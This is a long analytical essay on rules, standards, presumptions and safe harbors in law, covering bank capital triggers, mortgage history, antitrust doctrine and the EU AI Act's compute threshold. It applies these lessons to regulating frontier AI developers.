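The legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin, in *Presumptive Positivism and Trivial Cases*, doubts that rules of Schauer's kind hold up under such pressure. She argues that if judges set a rule aside whenever its result seems bad enough, it will bind them mostly in cases they don't care much about. Judges may follow a speed limit they disagree with, but they will keep remaking the rules on the death penalty. A rule's designers usually care most about the serious cases, where, by her argument, the rule will be weakest. A rule against releasing dangerous AI models would be under the most pressure when a very valuable model had just failed its test.

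*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that even wise and honest officials can do better with a rule when people act on what they expect officials to do later. Until then, the economist Stanley Fischer recalled in 1988, the case for rules in monetary policy had long faced the obvious objection that officials with discretion could choose to do whatever a good rule would require, so discretion seemed at least as good.

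One of their examples concerns houses on a flood plain. Suppose 100 families would each gain $50,000 from living by a river, or $5 million in all. Floods would do $30 million of damage to their houses, which $20 million of levees would prevent. It would be best if nobody built there, so the government announces that it will never pay for levees. But once the houses exist, the levees cost less than the damage they prevent, so a government that cares about its citizens will build them. The families foresee this and build. Society spends $20 million to gain $5 million, although nobody was foolish or corrupt. If the government couldn't build levees, each family would expect to lose $300,000 for a gain of $50,000 and so would not build.

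Economists call this time inconsistency, because the best plan today is no longer the best choice when it has to be carried out. The single firm in Kotowski and colleagues' model relied on this inconsistency when it left out a precaution that would be too expensive to add later. An AI developer could do the same if a regulator threatened to block any model trained without certain precautions.

### How small exceptions add up

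Officials can also undo a rule gradually by making exceptions that each seem harmless. In a 1985 article, Schauer described a slippery-slope argument as one that accepts that the present case is harmless but warns that allowing it makes a dangerous case more likely later. He thought the danger depended on vague language or on later decision makers who fail to grasp a distinction. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), partly disagreed, arguing that people may see the difference between two steps and still take the second because the first made it cheaper or more popular. A clear line should therefore prevent most slides if Schauer is right, but only some if Volokh is.

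A clear line works best where the problem is vagueness. Suppose a supervisor must close any bank that is "too weak" and tries to treat similar banks alike, counting two banks as similar if their capital, as a percentage of assets, differs by no more than half a percentage point. The supervisor lets a bank with 6 percent stay open, then one with 5.5 percent because it resembles the first, then one with 5 percent. After ten such steps, a bank with 1 percent stays open. This example is adapted from *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2003), which points out that it is a mistake to assume that if the first bank is similar to the second and the second to the third, the first must be similar to the third. A rule that closes every bank at 2 percent or below prevents this, because the supervisor must close a bank at 1.9 percent even though it closely resembles one at 2.1.

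A bright-line rule also helps judges resist making exceptions out of sympathy. Rizzo and Whitman describe judges who would like to spare a poor defendant from paying large damages but worry about their reputations if they ignore precedent. Only an unusually compassionate judge makes the first exception. The next judge can cite it, so the second exception poses less risk to that judge's reputation, and eventually most judges think the courts have become too lenient. If the rule gives judges no power to make exceptions, the first one is much harder to justify.

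Complicated compromises can give way because they are tiresome to apply. In *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh recalls that the US Supreme Court came within one vote of ending the exception that lets governments punish obscenity, partly because judges found the test so hard to use. A bright-line rule avoids this problem because it is easy to apply.

But a bright-line rule can still give way. Rizzo and Whitman imagine a rule that allows the execution of murderers with an IQ of 70 or more, and ask why a murderer with an IQ of 69 should be treated differently. The cutoff was somewhat arbitrary to begin with, so its defenders have no good answer, and the slippery slope can start again when lawmakers choose the number.

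Other slippery slopes don't depend on vagueness. Volokh's main example is gun registration, which might make confiscation more likely because the government would know which houses to search. If registration were burdensome enough to discourage people from buying guns, it would also leave fewer gun owners to vote against confiscation. A law could distinguish the two perfectly clearly without changing either effect. Registration may also change public attitudes, if people come to see a gun as something the government permits them to have.

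Voting can lead down a slippery slope even if nobody changes their mind. In Rizzo and Whitman's example, 51 percent of voters prefer generous welfare to the present system. Once they have it, a different 51 percent want to add tighter immigration controls. Yet 98 percent would have preferred the original system to the combination. A bright line in the welfare law wouldn't help, because voters change the law openly and deliberately at each step.

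These arguments are mostly theoretical. Volokh notes that confiscation of some guns followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, but says it is impossible to be sure that registration helped cause confiscation. *Living on a Slippery Slope*, a skeptical essay on such arguments, warns that they sway people even when the details are vague or missing. People who fear a slide may also reject a useful first step. For example, an AI developer might oppose a modest testing requirement it would otherwise accept, because it fears the requirement will lead to a ban.

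### Compulsory steps for failing banks

US banking law contains an attempt to replace discretion with compulsory steps. In the 1980s, supervisors often let failing banks and savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover. This was dangerous because the government insured their deposits. Suppose a bank owes depositors $1 billion but has only $980 million of assets. Closing it immediately would cost the insurance fund $20 million. If it stays open, it might make risky loans with an even chance of gaining $60 million or losing $160 million. The owners would be $40 million ahead if the loans succeeded and would lose nothing more if they failed, so they have reason to gamble. The fund's expected loss rises to $90 million. The supervisor also has reason to wait, because there is an even chance that the problem will disappear and closing a local bank is unpleasant.

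The crisis cost the deposit insurance funds more than $125 billion, according to *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996), a report by Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In 1991 Congress required regulators to take "prompt corrective action" as a bank's capital fell. Capital is the owners' stake in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors or the insurance fund do. The table shows the main capital levels regulators adopted in 1992. They have since raised some of these levels and added another measure.

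| Category | Total capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Core capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Core capital, as a share of average total assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | No compulsory steps |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more (3% for the strongest banks) | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
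| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% (3% for the strongest banks) | Must submit a plan to restore its capital, usually within 45 days, and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Regulator must go further, for example by making it sell shares or replace managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | – | – | Tangible equity of 2% or less of total assets | Regulator must normally appoint a receiver or conservator within 90 days |

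Risk-weighted assets count a risky loan more heavily than a safe government bond. A bank has to meet all three ratios to be well or adequately capitalized, so missing any one puts it in a lower category. A receiver takes over a failed bank and sells it or winds it up. Regulators can delay the takeover if they document why another course would better protect the insurance fund, but they have to reconsider the decision regularly.

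Studies before 2008 gave a mixed picture. The economists Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found that banks increased their capital in response to the new levels without taking on more credit risk to compensate. But David Jones and Kathleen Kuester King had applied the levels to banks from 1984 to 1989 and found that most of the troubled ones would not have counted as undercapitalized, so the compulsory steps would not have applied to them. Conditions were then easy for a few years, and no insured bank failed between June 2004 and February 2007.

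The financial crisis was a much harder test of prompt corrective action. More than 300 insured institutions failed between 2007 and June 2011, at an estimated cost of almost $60 billion to the insurance fund, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). The report sharply criticized triggers based only on capital, which pleased bankers who thought regulators focused on capital too much (American Banker's *GAO Becomes Bank Ally in Claiming Regulators Too Focused on Capital Levels*). Among the banks that failed, the fund's losses were not much lower where regulators had used prompt corrective action than where they hadn't, American Banker reported.

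That comparison suggests the steps often came too late, though it leaves out banks that raised more capital and survived, so it can't show that the system was useless. Capital is a lagging indicator. A property developer may run short of money in the spring and miss payments in the summer, but the bank's capital falls only when the bank records a loss on the loan, perhaps in the winter. If the bank will fail within two months of that, a 90-day deadline for closing it is too long to help.

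Silicon Valley Bank showed the same weakness in 2023. It was still officially well capitalized on the day depositors withdrew $42 billion, and it failed the next day. Its bonds had lost about $15 billion in value, almost as much as its equity, but accounting rules let it exclude most of that loss because it planned to keep the bonds until they matured.

A compulsory response cannot come before the indicator that triggers it. A compulsory pause triggered by an AI model's test score will help only if the score rises before the model becomes dangerous. GAO recommended that bank regulators consider additional triggers, but did not want to abandon compulsory action. Supervisors already had discretion to step in before capital fell, and GAO found that they had not used it consistently. Triggers based on earlier signs of trouble, such as a growing number of doubtful loans, would also catch more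 banks that would have recovered on their own.

### Who can change the rule

Even a well-chosen trigger may not bind an official who can change it. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board supervised savings institutions during the 1980s crisis and also set their minimum capital. As the institutions' losses grew, the Board cut the minimum from 5 percent to 4 percent in 1980 and to 3 percent in 1982. It also let them count items as capital that ordinary accounting would have excluded. These changes kept institutions in compliance that would otherwise have breached the rule.

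Interpretation can have the same effect. In May 2008 a senior official at the Board's successor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, let the mortgage lender IndyMac record $18 million of new capital as if it had arrived by the end of March. The Treasury's inspector general found that this kept IndyMac in the top category on paper. The bank failed in July. Courts can also soften a rule by interpretation, usually much more slowly.

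Schauer's reply is to separate the power to apply a rule from the power to revise it. If one body has both, the rule does little to restrain it. But Congress can't lower the minimum age for senators, which the Constitution sets at 30, just because a 28-year-old would do the job well. That would take a constitutional amendment, which the states would have to ratify. The economist David Henderson describes the Constitution, enforced by independent judges, as one answer to Kydland and Prescott's problem. Under this arrangement, anyone who wants an exception has to persuade somebody else, though some discretion remains.

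The 1991 banking law separated the two powers only partly. Congress wrote the 2 percent minimum for the lowest category into the statute, so regulators can't go below it, but let them set most of the other levels. A separate body with the power to amend a rule can still weaken it, as Congress did in 1994. The law had required regulators to set numerical limits for problem loans and earnings, which tend to show trouble sooner than capital does, and Congress let them use general guidelines instead. In 2011, GAO recommended triggers other than capital.

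An amendment that takes effect only after a delay is less useful to anyone who wants it now. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress legislate rules for economic policy that would take effect only after two years. On the flood plain, a two-year wait to repeal a ban on levees would leave the houses exposed, so fewer families would risk building there. An AI developer with a finished model would gain little from a change that took effect after several newer models had replaced it. But a mistaken rule would also stay in force for two years, so the law would need an exception for emergencies, and people would argue about what counts as one.

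Publicity makes it harder to change a rule for one company's benefit. When a bank failure causes a large loss to the insurance fund, the regulator's inspector general has to report on how the regulator supervised the bank and whether it took prompt corrective action. Officials who bend the rule therefore risk exposure, but only after the bank has failed. Publicity works less well against small changes because, as Volokh points out, most people reasonably ignore them and leave them to those who care intensely. He suggests opposing even small changes in sensitive areas unless their benefits are large.

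An AI company that writes its own safety limits, interprets them and can revise them overnight has much the same freedom as the Bank Board had in 1982. If the company had to announce a change months in advance and get an outside body's consent, it would have a much harder time relaxing a limit just because its newest model had crossed it.

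## How rules soften into standards and standards harden into rules

For centuries, English and American lenders wrote strict terms into their loans on land, judges softened them, and lenders wrote new ones. In *Crystals and Mud in Property Law* (1988), the legal scholar Carol Rose used this history to argue that property law moves back and forth between clear rules, which she called crystals, and vague standards, which she called mud. According to Rose, this happens even when nobody is corrupt or under political pressure.

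### Mortgages

In the fifteenth century, a borrower typically transferred land to the lender as security and got it back by repaying the debt on an agreed day. A borrower who missed that day for any reason lost the land for good, and presumably any money already paid. Dishonest lenders could exploit this clear rule. The legal writer Thomas Littleton warned borrowers to specify the time and place of repayment, because otherwise the lender only had to be somewhere in England and might keep the land if the borrower couldn't find him. Rose imagines a lender hiding in the woods until the day had passed.

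Borrowers found help in the courts of equity, separate English courts that could grant relief when the common law was too harsh. By the eighteenth century these courts regularly gave borrowers more time, even for weak excuses. In 1740 one borrower won another six months despite three earlier extensions and a promise not to ask again. Chief Justice Hale had already complained in 1672 that with equity growing this way, "we know not whither we shall go". A later judge explained that, depending on the circumstances, a court might allow more time even after its "final" order giving the lender the land.

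Lenders tried to recover their certainty by contract. Some had the borrower promise separately to give up the right to repay late, but in 1878 the US Supreme Court held that a borrower could not waive that right by agreement. Others used installment land contracts instead of mortgages, under which the seller keeps the title until the buyer has made every payment. In the 1890s California's courts enforced these contracts strictly, giving a buyer who defaulted no extra time and no refund.

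Suppose a buyer has paid $19,000 of a $20,000 price and misses the last $1,000. Under the strict rule, the seller keeps the house and the $19,000. Lawyers call such a disproportionate loss a forfeiture. By the 1960s California's judges were becoming less willing to allow forfeitures. In 1971 the state's supreme court gave relief to an elderly woman who had stopped paying because she wrongly thought she was being cheated. The courts now treated installment contracts as mortgages in effect, so sellers again could not be sure when a buyer's time to pay had run out.

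### Land records

The law on recording land sales went through similar changes. Under the common law, if an owner fraudulently sold the same field twice, the first buyer kept it and the second got nothing, even though he had no way of discovering the first sale. Henry VIII tried to introduce public registration in 1536, but his statute covered only some kinds of transfer, so lawyers used other kinds. Massachusetts passed a broader law in 1640, and other American colonies followed. Read literally, these laws gave the land to whichever buyer recorded the purchase first, so a buyer could rely on the records and ignore everything else.

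Then people forgot to record their purchases, or clerks filed them in the wrong book. Some second buyers knew about the first sale and hurried to record their own. By the early nineteenth century, Britain's equity courts would not let such a buyer win, and American legislatures adopted the same exception. When Rose wrote, only Louisiana and North Carolina still applied the original rule strictly. Other states applied a standard, under which a buyer could lose to an earlier, unrecorded owner he should have known about. In a 1953 Wisconsin case, the court held that a buyer should have asked who had been spreading manure on the land.

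Buyers now pay for title searches and insurance, which restore some of the certainty. Reformers have promoted the Torrens system, in which an official certificate is supposed to list every claim on a property. But the system has exceptions for government liens and fraud, and some courts have added one for simple mistakes. In some places that have long used the system, judges have gone back to ruling against buyers who knew, or should have known, about an unregistered claim.

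### Why the law keeps changing direction

A common economic explanation, associated with Harold Demsetz, is that people define property more sharply as it becomes scarcer. When European demand for fur hats made animals scarcer, Native American hunters developed exclusive rights to hunting grounds, because fighting over the animals had become a greater burden than settling who owned what. This helps explain why people write clear rules for valuable things, but not why courts soften them again. Rose also found no noticeable connection between scarcity and the form of the law.

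Thomas Merrill explains the choice between rules and standards by how easily people can make a deal. Somebody who wants to cross a field can ask its owner, so the law of trespass can be strict. A factory whose smoke covers a town can't negotiate with every resident, so a court has to weigh the harm against the benefit. This explanation fits less well with mortgages and house sales, which involve only two parties who have already made a deal. In house sales, courts still replaced the old rule of "buyer beware" with a vague duty to disclose important defects.

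The historian P. S. Atiyah divided English contract law into long eras. He argued that between about 1770 and 1870, courts and Parliament enforced strict rules to teach an unruly population the foresight that a market economy needed. Rose asked why people would need less of this discipline later, and pointed to strict religious codes that seem to have little to do with economic discipline.

Rose made more use of Albert Hirschman, who thought people swing between private life and public affairs because each eventually disappoints them. Rules and standards might likewise each make people dissatisfied enough to turn to the other. But Hirschman wasn't writing about law, so Rose still had to explain what went wrong with each form.

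Her answer is that people overuse clear rules. "First in time, first in right" works in a village where everybody hears about every sale, but it ruins innocent buyers in a market full of strangers. An overused rule eventually causes a forfeiture, and people like the lender in the woods start looking for chances to cause one. Judges see the loss after it has happened, with the borrower in front of them, and some soften the rule. As exceptions accumulate, uncertainty becomes expensive. Legislatures and people drafting contracts then write a new clear rule, because they are planning ahead and can't yet see who will be unlucky.

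This fits mortgages well, but the division between judges and legislatures is less clear in the land records, where American legislatures wrote the softer rule. H2O's *Crystals and Mud in Property Law*, a casebook chapter that introduces Rose's essay, also credits both legislatures and courts with protecting debtors. Rose's examples can't show how common the cycle is, because she selected them to illustrate it. She thought the cycle mattered mainly in dealings between strangers. Companies that expect to do business again usually adjust their agreements when something goes wrong instead of insisting on a forfeiture.

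### How precedents harden a standard

Judges also make standards more precise, often just by deciding cases. Coenen (2014), in *Rules Against Rulification*, imagines a theme park ride open to anyone "mature enough to ride". One decision turns away a twelve-year-old, and another admits a thirteen-year-old who is otherwise much the same. A third holds that anyone who cuts in line is too immature. If later decisions must follow these, being a teenager counts in a rider's favor, and cutting in line always disqualifies a rider. The standard's wording hasn't changed, but people who know the decisions can predict the outcome much as they could under a rule. In Kaplow's cost model, the same process makes a standard cheaper to apply over time.

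Schauer called this "rulification" in *The Tyranny of Choice and the Rulification of Standards* (2005). He focused mainly on judges who do this on purpose, by adding three- and four-part tests to a standard. *Stepification* (2021) describes a recent example. Judges had a two-step test for deciding when to accept an agency's reading of its own regulations. Litigants asked the Supreme Court to replace it with a looser list of factors, but the Court produced a test with arguably five steps.

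Lower courts can harden a standard more easily than they can soften a rule. If a higher court has required riders to be "mature enough", a lower court can set a minimum age without contradicting it. But a lower court would contradict a rule that riders must be five feet tall if it admitted a mature rider of four feet eleven. A court that wants its standard to stay open therefore has to say so. Florida's supreme court, for example, required police to produce a checklist of records before a drug-sniffing dog's alert could justify a search. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the checklist and told judges to consider all the circumstances.

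That may not keep the standard open for long. *Rules, Standards, Sentencing, and the Nature of Law* (Covey, 2016) describes how the Supreme Court has turned its standards for police searches into narrower rules, such as the rule that an alert by a trained dog is enough to justify a search.

Covey argues that rules and standards converge in practice, because officials also soften rules by choosing when to enforce them. When the speed limit on Atlanta's highways was 55 mph, he estimated that traffic averaged about 65 and many drivers went faster than 75, so in practice the limit was the speed a patrol officer considered unsafe. California's "three strikes" law required at least 25 years in prison for a third serious offense. Yet a study of San Diego County in 1996 found that about three-quarters of the convicted defendants who had faced this charge were not sentenced under the law. Prosecutors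 used the threat of a three-strikes sentence to obtain guilty pleas.

In *Rule-based decision-making in the development of legal institutions in political environments*, a lecture at the International Criminal Court, Schauer (2005) agreed that rules and standards have converged somewhat, but thought they had ended up closer to rules. Equity, which once rescued borrowers from rigid rules, has become a system of rules. Schauer's explanation is partly political. People trusted English judges with wide discretion when they believed the judges would all see the same best answer, and trusted them less once they noticed that judges disagreed and didn't represent everyone.

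The convergence is far from complete. Yang found that the differences between federal judges' sentences doubled after the Sentencing Guidelines became advisory, which indicates that a law's form still makes a difference in practice.

### Minimum resale prices

US antitrust law has moved in both directions. In *Dr. Miles* (1911), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer could not agree with shops on a minimum price for its products. Such agreements became illegal "per se", so a manufacturer lost the case if the agreement was proved. Courts judge most other business agreements under the "rule of reason", which is a standard despite its name. They decide whether the agreement does more harm than good to competition.

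For several decades, judges expanded the list of practices that were illegal per se. *Rule or Reason?* (Carrier and Lemley, 2025) attributes this partly to judges who had seen many cases of one kind and felt confident condemning the next. The Supreme Court had created the rule of reason, which is a standard, but in 1982 it explained that once experience let it "predict with confidence" that a practice would fail that standard, it would apply a rule instead and conclusively presume the practice unreasonable.

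By then the Court had already begun to move the other way. Economists had argued that some agreements between manufacturers and shops help customers. For example, a shop may spend money demonstrating stereos and then lose the sale to a discounter that offers no demonstrations. A minimum price prevents this. In *Leegin* (2007), the Court overruled *Dr. Miles* and put minimum resale prices under the rule of reason. Nobody in these cases resembles the buyer who lost a house over one missed payment. The Court softened the rule mainly because its view of the economics had changed, a cause that Rose's account doesn't emphasize.

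Manufacturers had already gotten around the old rule by influencing shops' prices without a formal agreement. *Leegin and the Economics of Resale Price Maintenance* reports that minimum prices became more common after 2007, but that avoiding the appearance of an agreement remained important.

The Court expected lower courts to make the new standard more definite. A brief by the American Antitrust Institute (2009) quotes the Court's instruction to "establish the litigation structure" that would eliminate harmful agreements. Lambert's *Dr. Miles Is Dead. Now What?* assessed six of the designs scholars offered. But relatively few cases tested the new standard, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. Even the shop that had sued Leegin never got a ruling on whether the minimum prices did harm, because the lower courts dismissed its case when it returned to them, mainly because the shop had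 not identified a plausible market in which competition had suffered.

*The Rule of Reason* (Carrier 2009) compares counts of court decisions from two periods to show how the rule of reason has worked across antitrust law. Carrier and Lemley report a later update.

| Period | Final judgments | Plaintiff failed to show harm to competition | Court weighed harms against benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1999 | 495 | 84% | 20 cases |
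| 1999–2009 | 222 | 97% | 5 cases |
| 2009–2021 | 180 | Not reported | 1 case |

Defendants won 221 of the 222 cases in the middle period. That figure makes these lawsuits look more hopeless than they are, because it leaves out settlements and jury verdicts. Nearly all the judgments came before trial, when a strong claim is more likely to survive or settle than to win outright. But courts have almost stopped weighing harms against benefits, which is supposed to be the central step of the standard. Carrier and Lemley call the result "all rule and no reason", and the Supreme Court left the step out when it described the test in 2021.

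*Rules Versus Standards in Antitrust Adjudication* (Crane 2007) described antitrust as moving gradually from rules to standards as technical expertise replaced ideology. That fits the doctrine well, but the counts suggest that judges were meanwhile turning the main standard into a requirement for one kind of proof. Carrier and Lemley think judges did this because weighing economic evidence is hard and judges aren't economists. But the judges' shortcuts also involve economic judgments, which are often wrong or at least debatable. A standard can therefore become predictable without becoming accurate if adjudicators settle on whatever is easiest to check.

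### What the cycle needs

The mortgage cycle depended on a steady supply of cases, and with each mistake a borrower lost a house or a lender lost some money. Courts issued 897 final judgments under the rule of reason in 44 years, enough for judges to develop habits, though not necessarily good ones.

Courts would hear far fewer lawsuits over AI catastrophes. If ten frontier developers each had a 1 percent chance per year of causing a serious case, courts would see one about every ten years. By the time of each new judgment, the models in the previous case would be long out of date. A duty of reasonable care would therefore stay about as vague as when it was enacted, and if the first serious case were a catastrophe, the court could clarify the duty only after people had been harmed.

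Decisions made before release could turn a standard into rules sooner. A regulator that reviewed 40 models a year and published its reasons would have 400 precedents within a decade. But it would seldom learn whether a model it had rejected would have done any harm, and a dangerous model it had approved might seem fine for years. The antitrust cases suggest that overstretched officials will gradually reduce the standard to a few tests they know how to apply, and that developers will then learn to pass them.

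A rule softens only if people can see hard cases and some body has the power to grant relief. A strict AI rule would soon produce hard cases. A developer whose safe model failed to qualify could show a court or an agency exactly how much money it had lost, and might bring patients waiting for a drug the model could help design. But people the rule had saved from a catastrophe would not know it. After several years without a catastrophe, officials could easily conclude that the rule had been too strict, even though the rule might have prevented one. A developer that had written the rule for itself could grant itself relief without going to a court or an agency.

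Courts softened mortgage rules, but lenders pushed back, because a lender who lost money through a court's leniency could write a stricter contract the following week. After an AI catastrophe, there may be no similar chance to tighten the rule. A legislature could create some of that opposing pressure in advance by requiring anyone who wants to relax the rule to show both that it is expensive and that the danger has fallen.

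## Rebuttable presumptions and safe harbors

Some of California's speed limits are rebuttable presumptions. A driver who exceeds one has broken the law unless she shows that her speed was safe in the conditions. The court applies the limit as a rule if she offers no evidence, and otherwise judges her speed by a standard of safety.

There are other ways to attach a number to a standard. Suppose a state bans "excessive speed" and adds one number to the ban.

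| Form | The added number | Who has to prove what | Result if nobody offers more evidence than the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption of violation | Above 55 mph is excessive unless the driver proves otherwise | Police prove the speed, and the driver proves it was safe | A driver at 60 loses |
| Safe harbor | 45 mph or less is never excessive | Above 45, police prove the speed was excessive | A driver at 60 wins |
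| Sure shipwreck | Above 90 mph is always excessive | Up to 90, police prove the speed was excessive | A driver at 60 wins, and a driver at 95 loses whatever she proves |

Susan Morse's *Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks* (2016) compares the last two forms. Acting outside a safe harbor is not an offense in itself. *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (2025), from the University of Texas School of Law, gives the example of E-Verify, the US government's system for checking whether a new employee may work. An employee outside the safe harbor may need other proof, such as a green card, but is not working illegally for that reason alone. If Montana had added a safe harbor of 70 mph to its vague speed law, drivers would have known that 70 mph was legal, but a court would still have had to decide whether Rudy Stanko's 85 mph was.

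A presumption can shift either of two burdens. The burden of production is the duty to offer some evidence, and whoever bears the burden of persuasion loses if the adjudicator remains unsure. Suppose a developer's expert says a model is safe, the regulator's expert says it is dangerous, and they are equally convincing. The developer wins if it only had to produce evidence, but loses if it had to persuade the adjudicator. If a missed danger does a thousand times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should bear the burden of persuasion.

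### What a presumption saves

Suppose 100 AI models cross a threshold and a full review of each costs the regulator $1 million. Reviewing all of them would cost $100 million. If the law instead requires safeguards for every model over the threshold unless its developer contests the requirement, and the developers of only ten models do, the reviews would cost $10 million.

The saving is worthwhile only if the ten developers who contest the presumption are the ones whose models are harmless. Suppose the safeguards cost each developer $10 million and preparing a case costs $1 million. Ten of the models are harmless, and their developers each have a 90 percent chance of proving it. They contest because they can expect to avoid $9 million in safeguard costs, far more than they spend on the case. The other 90 models are dangerous, and their developers each have a 5 percent chance of fooling the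 reviewers. They accept the safeguards because contesting would save them only $500,000 on average, less than the cost of preparing a case.

Now suppose the tests are so crude that reviewers can't tell dangerous models from harmless ones, and every developer has a 50 percent chance of winning an exemption. Contesting is then worth $5 million to each developer, so all 100 contest. The regulator spends $100 million on reviews after all and exempts about 45 dangerous models and five harmless ones. Refusing every rebuttal would have been much safer. It would have cost the ten harmless developers $100 million in needless safeguards, the same amount the regulator spent on reviews.

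High stakes can cause the same rush even when the reviewers are good. If the safeguards would delay a release and cost its developer $100 million, a 5 percent chance of escaping them is worth $5 million, so developers of dangerous models will bring challenges too. A $5 million fee for each review would deter them, while the developer of a harmless model, expecting to save $90 million, would still pay it. The regulator can also require the safeguards while it decides, so that a hopeless challenge doesn't postpone them.

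### Bank mergers and company forecasts

The US ban on mergers that may substantially lessen competition is a standard. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court added a presumption to it. Two of the largest banks in the Philadelphia area wanted to merge, and together they would have held at least 30 percent of the area's commercial banking. The Court held that a merger that gives one company an undue share of the market and significantly increases concentration is illegal unless evidence clearly shows that it is unlikely to harm competition. The Court did not specify the smallest share that would be undue, but it was clear that 30 percent was enough. The banks argued that Philadelphia needed a bigger bank to attract business, but the Court rejected this as irrelevant.

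The federal antitrust agencies later gave the presumption a numerical test. They square each company's percentage share of the market and add the results. Five companies with 20 percent each give 5 × 20² = 2,000. If two of them merge, the total rises to 40² + 3 × 20² = 2,800. Under the agencies' 2023 guidelines, which don't bind courts, a merger is presumed illegal if it raises the total by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800, so this one would be.

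The best rebuttals show that market share is misleading in the particular case. In *General Dynamics* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed a merger involving a coal company with large past sales because the company had committed nearly all its reserves to existing customers and could hardly compete for new ones.

Congress created a safe harbor in 1995 for companies that publish forecasts. Investors who lost money when a forecast turned out wrong often sued for fraud, and companies complained that this discouraged them from forecasting. Under the law, investors can't win damages over a forecast if the company labeled it as one and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong. Without such warnings, investors still have to prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. The safe harbor doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares to the public, and the SEC can still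 bring its own case. Companies save money largely because a judge can often dismiss a lawsuit by reading the forecast and its warnings, before the parties start exchanging documents.

But "meaningful" is itself a standard. In 2004 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Baxter, a maker of medical products, whose warnings had stayed the same while its business changed. Without more evidence, the court couldn't tell whether Baxter had named the risks that Baxter itself thought most important. Most courts also hold that meaningful warnings protect a forecast even if the speaker knew it was false. Another appeals court said in 2005 that Congress had granted, within limits, "a license to defraud".

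### How these hybrids fail

People tend to do just enough to qualify for a safe harbor. *Convergence versus bunching* (2015), a short notice of Morse's article, reports her argument that safe harbors and sure shipwrecks create different incentives. Suppose AI developers must test their models "adequately", and one would choose 100 hours, another 200 and a third 400. If 200 hours is a safe harbor, the first developer may test more to gain certainty, but the third may test less, because its extra 200 hours no longer improve its legal position. If testing for less than 150 hours is a sure shipwreck, the first developer has to test more and the third has no new reason to test less. A sure shipwreck is therefore safer when a lawmaker knows what is clearly too little but not what is enough.

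Industry can also write the safe harbor. The US law on children's online privacy lets industry groups write guidelines, and companies that follow guidelines approved by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) count as complying with the law. The groups also monitor their own members, and a group that depends on members' fees has a reason to be lenient. In 2021 one group, Aristotle, left the program after FTC staff warned that it might not be monitoring its members properly.

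Judges and officials develop many safe harbors themselves. Davies (2026), in *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors*, observes that Congress almost never uses the label in the titles of statutes, though it is common elsewhere in the law. One of his examples is the US law that protects websites from liability for their users' copyright violations, provided the websites remove material when a copyright owner complains. A website therefore has reason to remove even a lawful video, since the uploader bears most of the loss. Morse (2025), in *The Truth About Safe Harbors*, argues that such harm to third parties is especially likely when intermediaries apply a safe harbor, partly because they dislike risk. An AI developer with a safe harbor for blocking questions about pathogens might similarly refuse to help vaccine researchers.

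Rebutting a presumption can become routine. In 1990 a federal appeals court allowed a merger between two makers of underground drilling rigs that together had about three-quarters of recent US sales, partly because the buyers were sophisticated. The court also rejected the demand that merging companies make a clear showing to rebut the presumption. Once they produced enough evidence to cast doubt on it, the government had to persuade the court. The presumption, which in 1963 had shifted the burden of persuasion to the companies, now shifted little more than the burden of producing evidence. Companies that go to trial over a merger now normally hire economists to contest the presumption, and the court hears much of the evidence that the presumption was meant to make unnecessary.

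### The European Union's presumption

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is in this class if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This test is a standard, and what satisfies it changes as models improve. Article 51 adds a presumption that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This count, called training compute, is an imperfect proxy for danger, but a developer can estimate it before training begins.

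According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the developer must estimate the compute used to train its model. If it expects to exceed the threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, report the estimate to two significant figures and explain how it was calculated. If it expects to stay below, it must keep tracking the model's total compute, because later training counts too.

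Under Article 52, the developer may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. It should supply actual or forecast benchmark scores, and the Commission strongly advises it to add details such as the model's design, its training data and the tools it will use. The Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold and whether it is among the most advanced models at the time. The developer must call the presumption "manifestly" into question, so a merely plausible case should fail. Before rejecting the argument, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision and let it respond.

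A developer can't rebut the presumption by describing its safeguards. This is sensible, because the class is meant to identify the developers whose safeguards need assessing. If a developer could take a model out of the class by adding a filter against questions about pathogens, it would no longer have to show the Commission that the filter worked.

The duties apply from the time a model first qualifies, including while the Commission considers the developer's arguments. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day the developer learns of the decision. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts later change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

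Contesting the presumption should be easier for a harmless model, since a weak model gets low benchmark scores even when tested carefully. But the developer of a strong model could also get low scores by testing it carelessly or without the tools it will have after release. The other technical details make this harder to hide, and the Commission can reverse a decision based on misleading information.

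The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This power is meant to cover developers who stop just short of the threshold. The Commission considers factors such as benchmark results, training data and the number of users. A developer whose model is designated has to wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider, and must give new reasons.

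The Commission can change the threshold through a "delegated act", which the European Parliament or the Council, representing the member states, can block. The powers to apply and revise the threshold are therefore only partly separate. If the threshold stays fixed as ordinary models come to exceed it, more developers will have good grounds for rebuttal, and the Commission will spend more of its time on exemptions.

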